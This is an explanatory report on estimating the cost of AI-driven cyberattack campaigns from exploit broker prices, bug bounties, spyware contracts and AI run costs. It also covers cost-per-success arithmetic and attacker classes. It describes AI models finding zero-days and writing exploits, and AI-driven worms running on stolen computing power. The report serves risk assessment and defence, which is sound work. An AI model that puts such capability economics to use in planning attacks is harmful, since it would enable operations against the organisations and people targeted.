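# Estimating the cost of AI-driven cyberattack campaigns from vulnerability market prices and run costs

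## What a campaign's cost consists of

A cyberattack campaign is an entire operation against one or more targets, from the first preparations to the attacker's intended result, such as a ransom, a set of copied files or a stopped factory. Attackers seldom publish their accounts, so analysts estimate what a campaign costs from known prices or costs, called cost anchors. The usual anchors are the prices brokers advertise for code that attacks secret software flaws, the rewards software makers pay for reports of flaws, reconstructed budgets of past attacks, and the bills for running AI models that find or exploit flaws. Interest in these estimates has grown as AI models have taken on work that used to require skilled specialists, because cheaper attacks could bring in more attackers.

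Published cost figures range from tens of dollars to more than a billion. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of a model from the AI company Anthropic found a critical flaw in the operating system OpenBSD for under $50. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research non-profit GovAI, puts brokers' prices for the most powerful attack code at $1 million to $7 million. It also cites estimates of $1 billion to $2 billion for Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

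These figures can all be right because they measure different things. The $50 covers one successful run in a search of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total, and nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The brokers' millions are the price of code that the buyer expects to be exclusive and working. The Stuxnet estimates cover an entire operation, including mock centrifuges for testing and extensive human intelligence work.

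### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. For example, a file server program that accountancy firms use to receive clients' documents might, in one rare case, fail to check whether a visitor has logged in. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow. In this example, it would run the attacker's own commands on the firm's machine. If the operating system tightly restricts the program, those commands can do little, and the attacker needs a second exploit, for a flaw in the operating system, to gain an administrator's rights. The two exploits together form an exploit chain.

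Exploit chains have grown longer as defences have improved. Before 2017, the US National Security Agency could gain deep control of Windows machines with a single exploit, EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti think this would now take three or four. They call an exploit elite if it needs no action by the victim, runs code remotely with high privileges and works on more than 10 million systems. An exploit for the accountants' file server would fall well short of that standard.

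As long as the program's maker does not know about the missing login check, the vulnerability and any exploit for it are called zero-days. Once the maker publishes a fix, called a patch, the vulnerability becomes an n-day. It is then publicly known, but attackers can still exploit it at every firm that has not installed the patch. An n-day usually costs an attacker less because the patch shows where the flaw is.

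A run is one attempt by an AI agent at a task, from prompt to final output, and a search is a set of runs that look for unknown vulnerabilities. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks results. The Mythos Preview tests used a simple scaffold that started an isolated copy of the target program and prompted the model with a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. It assigned each run a different file, starting with those most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then used another run to check whether the reported vulnerabilities were real and interesting.

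The run cost is the bill for model use and computing. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those rates, a run that reads four million tokens and writes 400,000 would cost $30, plus the cost of the machines on which the agent tests its ideas.

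### The parts of the bill

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a defender's search into five parts: generating candidate reports, validating them, establishing their impact, preparing a fix, and the work of the maintainers who review and ship it. An attacker doesn't need the fix but has other expenses that a defender doesn't. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), uses a standard model with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Together, the two accounts suggest that an attacker's cost has six parts: finding a flaw, validating it, building a reliable exploit, infrastructure and delivery, operating inside the target, and turning access into money or some other effect.

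The cost of finding a flaw includes every run, or every month of an expert's time, that turns up nothing. Validation means checking that a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Where people do this work, its cost is the number of reports times the hours per report times the reviewer's hourly cost, and Pesoli and colleagues calculate that it can reach the same order of magnitude as the bill for running the model. The work required depends heavily on the kind of flaw. When a program reads or writes outside its own memory, standard tools distinguish real errors from false ones almost perfectly, but they help much less with errors of logic, such as the missing login check.

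Attackers can validate a model's findings less thoroughly than defenders must. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that if a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the revenue. This holds for an attacker with many potential victims. Against a single closely monitored target, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

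Turning a confirmed flaw into a reliable exploit takes further work. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including many that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, the model had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did chain flaws into exploits that give administrator rights to someone already on the machine. An attacker who needed remote access would have paid for the whole search without getting it.

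The remaining parts draw less attention, partly because fewer of their prices are public. Infrastructure and delivery cover the servers, accounts and messages that carry an exploit to its victim, and the payload, which does the intended damage once inside. Some of this is cheap. Halstead and Righetti cite a price of about $1,000 for ransomware or data-wiping payloads comparable to those in the large worm attacks of 2017. Operating inside the target takes more labour. At the accountancy firm, someone has to work out which machines hold the client records and reach them without setting off an alarm. Then the attacker has to negotiate a ransom and launder it, or find a buyer for the records. For sabotage, the last part can cost far more than the rest, as the mock centrifuges suggest.

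Failures add to every part of the cost. Pesoli and colleagues describe how a team may spend months without finding a suitable flaw, find one that gives no useful control, or build an exploit that the target's defences block. Attackers also have upkeep costs, because an exploit can stop working when the software changes and they must replace servers that defenders have identified and blocked.

### Price and cost

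The price a buyer pays for an exploit can differ from the cost of producing it. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the price depends on the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity, the legal risk and the available substitutes, while production cost only limits supply. Suppose the file-server exploit took $60,000 of work. A broker who sells to intelligence agencies might offer very little for it, and a hundred times more for a phone exploit that took the same effort.

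Halstead and Righetti treat an exploit's price as an upper limit on its development cost, assuming that each exploit has only one buyer. This limit is reasonable for the market as a whole, because sellers who keep losing money will leave. It is less reliable for a single exploit, because a team that has already spent more than the market will pay is still better off selling, and because the price of a successful find has to help cover failed searches. The limit also doesn't show how far below it the development cost lies, though for an attacker who buys the exploit, the cost is the price.

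Total, average and marginal cost also differ once an attacker uses an exploit more than once. Suppose the file-server exploit costs $60,000 to produce and each firm attacked costs another $200. Attacking one firm costs $60,200. Attacking 300 costs $120,000 in total, or $400 per firm on average, while the marginal cost, the cost of adding one more firm, stays at $200. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an extreme case, in which an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) runs on stolen computing power. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, although building the worm still costs money.

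### Cost per attempt and cost per success

Many published figures for AI are costs per attempt, whereas an attacker needs successes. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the conversion for language models in general:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. At $40 per run and a 2 percent success rate, the expected cost per success is $2,000. If p is zero, the expected cost is infinite.

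The $2,000 result is an average, so an attacker who budgets exactly that much could still fail. That amount pays for 50 runs, and the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the attacker needs 149 runs, which cost nearly $6,000.

The formula also gives wrong results when some targets are harder than others and the analyst uses an average success rate. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90 percent chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average is 50 percent, so the formula predicts two attempts per success, which is correct if each task is attempted once. But nine in ten of the tasks that fail are hard, so a second round takes about five and a half attempts per additional success. Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent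 on 500 software-repair tasks. Raising the limit from one attempt to four increased the completion rate from 59.7 to 70.0 percent and the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional completion from the fourth attempt cost about $10.

The arithmetic for software repair also applies to attacks. An attacker who will accept any victim can try each target once and abandon the failures, which takes two attempts per success in Huang's example. If the attacker needs one particular target and it turns out to be hard, they should expect to pay for ten attempts.

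A campaign has several stages, and a failure at a late stage wastes the money spent on earlier ones. Suppose that delivery costs $500 and works half the time, and that operating inside the target costs $3,000 and works a quarter of the time. Half of all attempts end at delivery, so an attempt costs $2,000 on average. One attempt in eight succeeds, so the expected cost per success is $16,000, compared with $3,500 for a single attempt that goes through both stages.

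### Why risk assessors want the figure

AI companies test how well their models can hack, but the scores don't measure how much harm a model might enable. Rodriguez and colleagues propose using the cost of attacks to connect the two. Expensive stages such as vulnerability research and exploit development have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and they think the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of those stages. They suggest tracking this much as statisticians track inflation, by re-estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

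A cost estimate helps determine how many actors could mount a given attack. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes using definitions from the research institute RAND, and take rough head counts for each class from a small survey of experts and forecasters.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
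| Individual professional | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Established criminal, terrorist or industrial-espionage group | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | 100–1,000 |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | 10–50 |
| State such as the US, China or Russia | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | About 5 |

On these figures, roughly a hundred to a thousand groups and states could afford an attack that costs $500,000. Reducing the cost to $50,000 adds no new class of attacker, but reducing it further to $8,000 adds between 10,000 and 100,000 individuals. The jumps are sharp because the classes are coarse, but they do show that the effect of a price cut depends on where it starts and ends. The comparison also counts time as a monetary cost, although hobbyists work unpaid, and it does not consider whether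 people who could afford an attack would want to carry one out.

The table rests on an assumption that *Offense at Scale*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, calls attacker scarcity. Under this assumption, sophisticated attacks need rare experts, who can pursue only so many targets. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them, even if its defences are weak, because they have more valuable targets. The 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have favoured popular software. For the same reason, they have favoured crude methods such as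 ransomware, which don't require studying each victim.

Cheap AI labour would change both choices by lowering the fixed cost of an exploit, which makes little-used software worth attacking, and the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that when attempts cost little, an attacker can fail at most of them and still make a profit. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues expected these effects mainly for simple flaws in obscure programs, because models then lagged well behind human experts. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and had written exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

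How much scarcity weakens depends partly on who can use such models. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, are less capable but harder to restrict. According to Aspen Digital, a British and American government evaluation rated one of them, Kimi K3, significantly below the leading models in cyber ability, but a researcher had already used it to find new vulnerabilities.

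It also depends on whether exploits were the limiting factor to begin with. Pesoli and colleagues note that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, which is often a stolen password or a bribed insider, and a cheaper exploit changes nothing for them until it costs less than those. The largest attacks may be limited by something other than exploits. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that would black out around 100 million people for about a week, and finds no single narrow technical bottleneck. The main constraint appears to be operational capacity, which cheaper exploits do not provide.

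## Prices paid for zero-day exploits

An attacker who cannot develop a zero-day exploit may be able to buy one. Nearly all public prices are offers, and outsiders seldom learn what buyers paid.

### Sellers and buyers

Researchers develop exploits alone, in small groups or for specialised companies. Some sell to brokers, which resell mostly to governments. Brokers including Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, Zerodium and the Russian firm Operation Zero have published what they are willing to pay. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, instead sells exploits and other hacking tools directly to the US government and selected allies. Spyware vendors such as NSO Group and Intellexa keep the exploit code to themselves and charge governments to use it against particular people's phones.

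*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four products: a flaw, a proven technique for turning the flaw into a useful ability, a full exploit chain, and access to the target's data. Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks most confusion about exploit prices comes from mixing these up. Software makers pay bounties for flaws, brokers buy techniques and chains, and intelligence services ultimately want access.

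The price of access comes closest to the cost of a finished operation, and it can be far lower than the price of an exploit chain. Ellis cites a March 2025 US indictment, according to which i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account. Leaked company files gave a price of about $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry, roughly a hundredth of what a broker offers for an iPhone exploit chain. I-Soon's customers paid for access, whether the firm got it with a zero-day, an older flaw or a stolen password.

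Prices at the top of the market are the hardest to observe. Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer whom Ellis quotes, said his former company took on new customers only if trusted existing customers introduced them. Outsiders therefore mostly have to infer what governments pay such companies.

### Advertised prices

In 2024 Crowdfense announced a $30 million programme for buying exploits. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compiles brokers' public lists as of early 2026, still gives the 2024 prices. The table combines these prices with figures from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. A zero-click exploit needs no action by the victim, a one-click exploit needs an action such as opening a link, and a full chain gives the attacker control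 of the device.

| Target | Type | Crowdfense's offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, through a text or picture message | Zero-click full chain | Up to $9 million | SecurityWeek |
| iPhone | Zero-click full chain | $5–7 million | Trend Micro |
| Android phone | Zero-click full chain | $5 million | Trend Micro |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | Not specified | $3–5 million | SC Media |
| Safari on a phone | One-click full chain | $2.5–3.5 million | Trend Micro |
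| Chrome on a phone | One-click full chain | $2–3 million | Trend Micro |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | Full chain | $1.5 million | Trend Micro |
| Windows | Zero-click full chain | $1 million | Trend Micro |

Crowdfense's price list explains a discrepancy in GovAI's worm report. Halstead and Righetti put brokers' prices for an elite exploit at $1 million to $7 million in the main text, but at $1 million to $9 million in an appendix. Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for an iPhone chain and up to $9 million for a chain that arrives by text or picture message, so $9 million is its actual maximum.

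The bottom of the range matters more for estimating the cost of a worm. A zero-click Windows chain is the closest item on the list to EternalBlue, the exploit used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, and Crowdfense offers a fifth to a seventh as much for it as for an iPhone chain. This is more likely because the broker's government customers want to read particular people's phones than because Windows is that much easier to attack. Using the iPhone price to estimate the cost of an attack on Windows networks would overstate the purchase price at least fivefold.

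Exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways between a company's network and the internet, are also much cheaper than phone exploits, according to Trend Micro. Attackers still use flaws in business equipment heavily. Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, of which 48 percent were in enterprise technologies. Multimillion-dollar prices therefore apply to only some of the exploits attackers use.

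Operation Zero has advertised the highest price, up to $20 million for a full exploit chain against an iPhone or Android phone. It made the offer in September 2023 and said that the end user was a "non-NATO country". SecurityWeek described this as a rise from $200,000, while other reports took $200,000 as the bottom of the new range. Ellis called the top figure "irrationally high" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Company Offers $20m For Non-NATO Mobile Exploits* and said that doing business with the firm would violate US sanctions.

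The same broker's offers for Telegram exploits vary widely with what the exploit can do. SecurityWeek reported up to $500,000 for a one-click exploit, $1.5 million for a zero-click exploit and $4 million for a full chain. Removing the need for a click triples the price, and a cost estimate that refers only to "a Telegram zero-day" could be wrong by a factor of eight.

Offers have risen steeply since 2019. SecurityWeek reported at the time that Crowdfense paid between $100,000 and $3 million. Its maximum tripled over the next five years. Zerodium's 2019 list went up to $2.5 million for Android and $2 million for the iPhone, according to CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. This was the first time an Android exploit had been worth more than its iPhone equivalent.

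Halstead and Righetti give two possible reasons for the rise. Better defences may have made exploits harder to develop, or exploits may have become more valuable to their users as more of the economy depends on software and cryptocurrency makes theft easier. Only the first would mean that development costs have gone up. Ellis reports some direct evidence for it from Dowd, who counted about five components needed to take full control of an iPhone in 2015 and about ten in 2019. It is unknown how much of the price increase is due to this added difficulty.

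### Spyware prices

Governments that buy spyware pay by the number of phones they want to infect. Halstead and Righetti collected vendors' offers, in which a zero-click or one-click exploit and the spyware it installs together cost $100,000 to $800,000 per device. They infer the exploit's value from these prices.

A basic package usually covers 10 to 20 devices, so one customer pays between $1 million and $16 million at the prices Halstead and Righetti found. A vendor sells the same product to many governments, and NSO Group alone has sold to 14 of the 27 EU member states, according to figures Ellis takes from the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Halstead and Righetti conclude that an exploit and its spyware together are worth at least tens of millions of dollars. They say it is hard to know how much of that value belongs to the spyware, but they judge that the exploits alone are worth well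 over $1 million and probably on the order of $10 million.

The last step is the weakest because no public source shows how much of the contracts' value comes from the exploits. If ten governments pay $5 million each and the exploits account for a fifth of the value, the exploits are worth $10 million. The revenue also covers engineers, servers and support, as well as new exploits when phone makers fix the old ones. If a vendor goes through four chains during its customers' contracts, each chain accounts for a quarter of the exploits' share.

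Halstead and Righetti reach a similar figure by a different method. They start from Apple and Google bounties of up to $1 million for chains that work on a single recent device or phone line, although Ellis reports that Apple raised its top payout for a full chain to $2 million in 2025. EternalBlue worked on about 400 million machines, so they think it would be worth millions today, plausibly around $10 million. Crowdfense offers $1 million for a zero-click Windows chain, which suggests a much lower price. The $10 million is best read as what a vendor with many government customers might earn from an elite exploit. A single buyer on the open market would probably pay less.

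The price per device is more useful for estimating the cost of a campaign than the inferred value of the exploit, because it covers finding the flaw, building and maintaining the chain, and the software that collects the data. An agency that wants to watch 15 people at $400,000 each pays $6 million and needs no exploit developers of its own.

### Completed sales

A criminal case in Washington provides a rare record of actual exploit sales. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who became general manager of Trenchant, stole at least eight of its exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The components were meant only for the US government and select allies. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87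 Months*. The US Treasury has since named Operation Zero as the buyer, as MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports.

Williams received $1.3 million for eight components, or about $162,000 each. Ellis compares this with the broker's advertised $20 million and concludes that a published price list shows the most a broker might pay. The conclusion is sound, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the $20 million was for a complete exploit chain against a phone, while Williams sold components. The contracts also promised him $500,000 per component, of which he had collected only about a third.

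Contract prices varied widely. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) gives three prices from court documents: about $240,000 for the first sale in 2022, $2 million in December 2023, and $500,000 in June 2025. The other five contracts therefore averaged roughly $250,000. The court document describes the $2 million as consistent with a bounty the broker advertised in September 2023, so the advertised and agreed prices were close in at least one case.

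Much of the money depended on the code continuing to work. The broker made the first payment only after confirming that an exploit worked, and made further payments if it kept working. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Under the June 2025 contract, he was to receive $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000. The last was due in September, but FBI agents confronted him in August.

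The buyer's payment also differed greatly from Trenchant's loss. Williams told the FBI that the theft of just two of the eight tools cost the company about $35 million. Prosecutors adopted that figure, which appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The court later set restitution at $10 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*. None of these sums measures what the tools cost to develop. A thief has no development costs to recover and can profit at almost any price, so the tools could easily have sold for less than Trenchant spent developing them.

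Brokers' commissions explain little of the difference between advertised and realised prices. Ellis cites two former brokers: Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, who charged 17 percent on sales to companies and 15 percent on sales to governments, and one known as "the grugq", who reported taking about 15 percent. At these rates, the seller would keep about $1.7 million of a $2 million sale.

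A seller who is paid in stages can receive less than the agreed price. Shwartz's buyers paid part of the price after about two weeks of validation and the rest over three to six months. A seller might agree to $1 million, with $400,000 paid after validation and the rest in six monthly payments of $100,000. If the software maker fixes the flaw after two monthly payments and the buyer stops paying, the seller gets $600,000.

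Some exploits do seem to sell for millions of dollars. Crowdfense announced that it had paid researchers $4.5 million in two months under its first programme, which offered $500,000 to $3 million for each full chain. At those prices, the total would cover two to nine chains. Although the figure comes from a press release meant to attract sellers, it is hard to reconcile with a typical price of $162,000 for a full chain.

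The Shadow Brokers' auction is the best-known failed sale. In 2016 the group said it had stolen hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and asked for $560 million for the whole collection, but it received bids of about $1,000. In January 2017 it offered individual tools for hundreds of thousands of dollars, again found little interest, and began giving them away. The tools it released that April included EternalBlue.

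The $1,000 understates what EternalBlue was worth because bidders could not inspect the goods or trust the seller. Halstead and Righetti explain that the group never told bidders it had EternalBlue. Losing bidders would not get their bitcoin back, and the winner had no assurance of receiving anything. Because of the publicity, a buyer could also expect attention from the authorities.

### Inferring development cost from price

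Halstead and Righetti treat an exploit's price as an upper limit on what it cost to develop. They estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, about a tenth of what brokers offer. If both ranges are roughly right, most of the price covers something other than developing that exploit.

Failed projects probably account for a large share of the price. If each attempt to build an exploit chain costs $400,000 and one in five succeeds, a company must earn $2 million per successful chain to break even. For an attacker developing an exploit in-house, $2 million is also a better cost estimate than $400,000, because the attacker will have to pay for failures too.

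Legal risk raises the price in some parts of the market. Williams received a prison sentence of more than seven years, and in February 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero that generally bar Americans from dealing with it. Operation Zero therefore has to outbid buyers who can offer a legal sale. Part of the gap between its $20 million and Crowdfense's $7 million may compensate sellers for that risk rather than reflect how hard phones are to attack.

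The upper limit also assumes a single buyer. Halstead and Righetti argue that buyers would consider an exploit burned once someone had used it. In practice, however, exploits do reach several users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit chain that multiple spyware vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups had been using in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had sold to the Russian broker.

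Whether this breaks the limit depends on who received the money. If a developer sells a chain to three customers at $5 million each, it could have spent almost $15 million and still made a profit, so the price of one sale no longer limits its costs. If the developer sells once and the buyer passes the code on, the developer's costs should still be below the single price. Public reports seldom show which happened.

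However, prices are pushed down because buyers cannot always test an exploit before paying. A seller who hands over the code for testing has given away what it was selling. Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict quoted by Halstead and Righetti, describes a market "flooded with lemons", in which many exploits are less reliable than their sellers first report. Buyers who cannot tell good exploits from bad ones will not pay the full price of a good one, so some sellers of good exploits leave the market. Halstead and Righetti conclude that broker prices probably understate what buyers would pay for an exploit they knew to be reliable.

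This also limits what analysts can infer about development costs from sale prices, because developers sell only if they can accept the going price. A more reliable exploit that cost $8 million to develop would not be sold for $5 million, so an analyst who looked only at completed sales would not learn of it. Staged payments and validation periods reduce the problem by letting the buyer stop paying if an exploit fails, but the buyer and seller must trust each other enough to sign a contract.

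Prices advertised by untrusted sellers are weak evidence of what a working exploit is worth. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a dark-web advertisement for an iPhone exploit chain that would supposedly work on current models. The seller wanted $17,000 for exclusive rights or as little as $900 for a shared copy. A broker could pay millions for a working chain of this kind, so the offer was probably worthless or greatly exaggerated.

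Buyers also have to pay for maintenance on top of the purchase price. Ellis estimates that on the best-defended targets, keeping an exploit chain working through software updates costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of its first use. In one of his examples, a chain bought for $7 million needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year. An attacker who carries out a single attack avoids most of that expense.

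Halstead and Righetti also use prices to infer who can develop elite exploits. They argue that hobbyists and individual professional hackers are so numerous that if either group could develop these exploits, supply would be very large and prices would quickly collapse. Elite exploits still sell for millions, so Halstead and Righetti conclude that neither group can make them.

The small size of the market supports this argument. In a preliminary, AI-assisted count, Halstead and Righetti found that known attacks used about one new elite exploit a year between 2020 and 2024, and five in 2025. The true numbers are higher, since many exploits stay secret. Even so, if 1% of 10,000 individual hackers each produced one elite exploit a year, they would add 100 to the annual supply. Crowdfense's $30 million budget would buy only four at $7 million each. Zerodium previously cut its offer for a one-click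 iPhone exploit chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, citing oversupply.

The argument depends on people who can build such exploits selling them to brokers. Some would prefer a legal bounty or use the exploit themselves, and others couldn't reach a buyer who trusted them. The argument also depends on public prices following the market. Crowdfense's 2024 offers were still current in early 2026, so a drop in what buyers actually paid could go unnoticed for a long time. High advertised prices are good evidence that elite exploits were scarce when the broker set those prices, but weaker evidence that they remained scarce afterward.

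### How AI has affected prices in 2026

Public price lists show no fall that AI could have caused. They would be unlikely to show one yet, because the newest compilation dates from early 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April. Any estimate of AI's effect on prices since then rests mainly on argument rather than price data.

Pesoli and colleagues do not expect the price of an exploit chain to fall to the cost of running a model. Buyers at the top of the market pay for a chain that works reliably on the right software versions, avoids detection and is sold only to them, and a cheap report of a flaw provides none of this. Pesoli and colleagues cite the precedent of fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing made some kinds of flaw much cheaper to find, but high-end exploit research stayed expensive because turning a crash into a dependable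 attack still took experts. This precedent is less reassuring now because recent models can both find flaws and write exploits.

Ellis sees the market splitting in two: a few governments pay millions for full exploit chains, many smaller customers such as local police forces buy cheap standard tools, and the trade in between is shrinking. Ellis says AI lowers the cost of finding a flaw, while better defences raise the cost of turning it into a working exploit. The evidence is that Zerodium lowered its price for one-click iPhone chains, while Crowdfense and Operation Zero raised their top offers to at least two or three times the 2019 level.

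Those price changes fit a split, but they are poor evidence that AI caused it. CERT-EU had already reported a $500,000 cut in Zerodium's iPhone price in 2019, and the large increases came in 2023 and 2024, when language models were of little use for this work. Ellis also argues that AI helps experts more than amateurs against the hardest targets. He cites a US government contest in August 2025 in which elite security teams built all three winning AI systems. But that contest took place eight months before Mythos Preview found serious flaws with only a simple scaffold.

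Exploits may also stop working sooner. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the term "half-day" for an exploit that is still unknown to the software's maker but attacks software that leading AI models examine constantly. Somebody else is likely to find the same flaw soon, so a buyer should assume from the start that the exploit will have a short life. The essay comes from Margin Research, a security firm with a commercial interest in how customers value such products, and it gives no sale prices.

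D'Antoine expects the change to make the market more volatile. A buyer already has to pay before inspecting an exploit, and now also risks finding that it duplicates several others in stock or that a rival has it too. Some customers may stop buying because they believe AI can supply all the exploits they need. The market could swing quickly between too many exploits and too few, depending on the target and on which open models are available. A fall in prices could therefore mean that exploits had become easier to make, as Halstead and Righetti's argument suggests, or only that buyers expected them to be short-lived.

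Ellis compares two 2017 studies of how often other people independently discover the same zero-days. RAND examined a private collection and found that outsiders discovered about 5.8 percent of the flaws a year. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center used public records and found rates between 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. At RAND's rate, an exploit has an 89 percent chance of going two years without anyone else finding the flaw. The chance is 61 percent at the Android rate, and it would be 25 percent if AI raised the rate to 50 percent.

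Ellis believes that AI is raising the rediscovery rate. This is plausible, but the studies he cites measure how well AI finds and reproduces flaws, and none measures rediscovery. Rediscovery also doesn't disable an exploit immediately, because the exploit keeps working until users install the fix. Ellis notes that AI has shortened the time it takes to find flaws far more than the time needed to get fixes onto people's devices.

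If exploits do become short-lived, the effect on campaign costs will depend on how long the attacker needs them. An intelligence agency that pays $5 million for an exploit chain and uses it for two years spends about $208,000 a month. If the price halves but the chain lasts only six months, the monthly cost doubles to about $417,000. A criminal group that needs the exploit for only a week pays half as much and is unaffected by its shorter life.

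## Bug bounties as a measure of cost

Bug bounties are rewards that software makers pay to people who privately report flaws in their products. They are better documented than exploit sales because makers publish their reward scales and often their total payments. This makes them a convenient stand-in for the cost of human work in claims about how much cheaper an AI model is.

### What a bounty buys

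Apple sets each reward by the outcome a researcher demonstrates, regardless of the route the attack takes through the system. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports that Google bases rewards for its open-source software on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project. Neither company's scale depends on effort, so a researcher who needs a year qualifies for the same reward as one who reaches the same result in a week.

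In return, the maker gets enough information to fix the flaw. Apple asks for a clear explanation and a working exploit, and tells researchers to avoid long descriptions written by AI tools. It pays its top rewards only for exploits that work on the latest devices and software, so an exploit chain that works only on three-year-old phones would not qualify for them, even if it were useful to an attacker.

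Companies that offer bounties want to fix the flaw, which makes the exploit useless, so they don't pay for secrecy, exclusive use or upkeep. This partly explains why Apple's top reward is well below the $5 million to $7 million that Crowdfense offers for an iPhone exploit chain.

The table shows Apple's main rewards since November 2025 and Google's since its 2026 revision, which HotHardware describes. The Titan M2 is a security chip in Google's Pixel phones, and persistence means the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts.

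| Attack | Earlier maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Apple device, no user action | $1 million | $2 million |
| Apple device, one click | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Apple device, by radio from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Apple device, locked and in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Pixel Titan M2, no user action, with persistence | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Pixel Titan M2, no user action, without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |

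Apple's $2 million reward is for attacks that reach the kernel. Bonuses can bring a reward to more than $5 million, for example if the attack also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. An attack over the network that needs no user action but does not reach the kernel earns at most $350,000, according to Apple.

Typical payments are much smaller. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, or about $44,000 each. Google paid a record total of over $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. heise's *Google* reports $17.1 million to 747 researchers, up from $11.8 million to 660 the year before, so the average per researcher rose from about $18,000 to $23,000.

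These averages leave out everyone who searched and earned nothing. "Sometimes you find nothing and you don't get paid," one bounty hunter said in Fortune (2025). They also leave out the unpaid months of people who eventually earned something.

### The Wiz and Irregular comparison

Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz have directly compared AI costs with bounties. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes ten websites they built for the test, each with a vulnerability modelled on a real case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine.

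| Real case behind the challenge | AI cost per success | Listed bounty |
|---|---|---|
| AI app-building platform | Under $1 | None |
| Airline | Under $1 | $3,000 |
| DeepSeek, an AI company | Under $1 | None |
| Domain registrar | $1–10 | $5,000 |
| Logistics company | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| Financial technology company | Under $1 | $2,000 |
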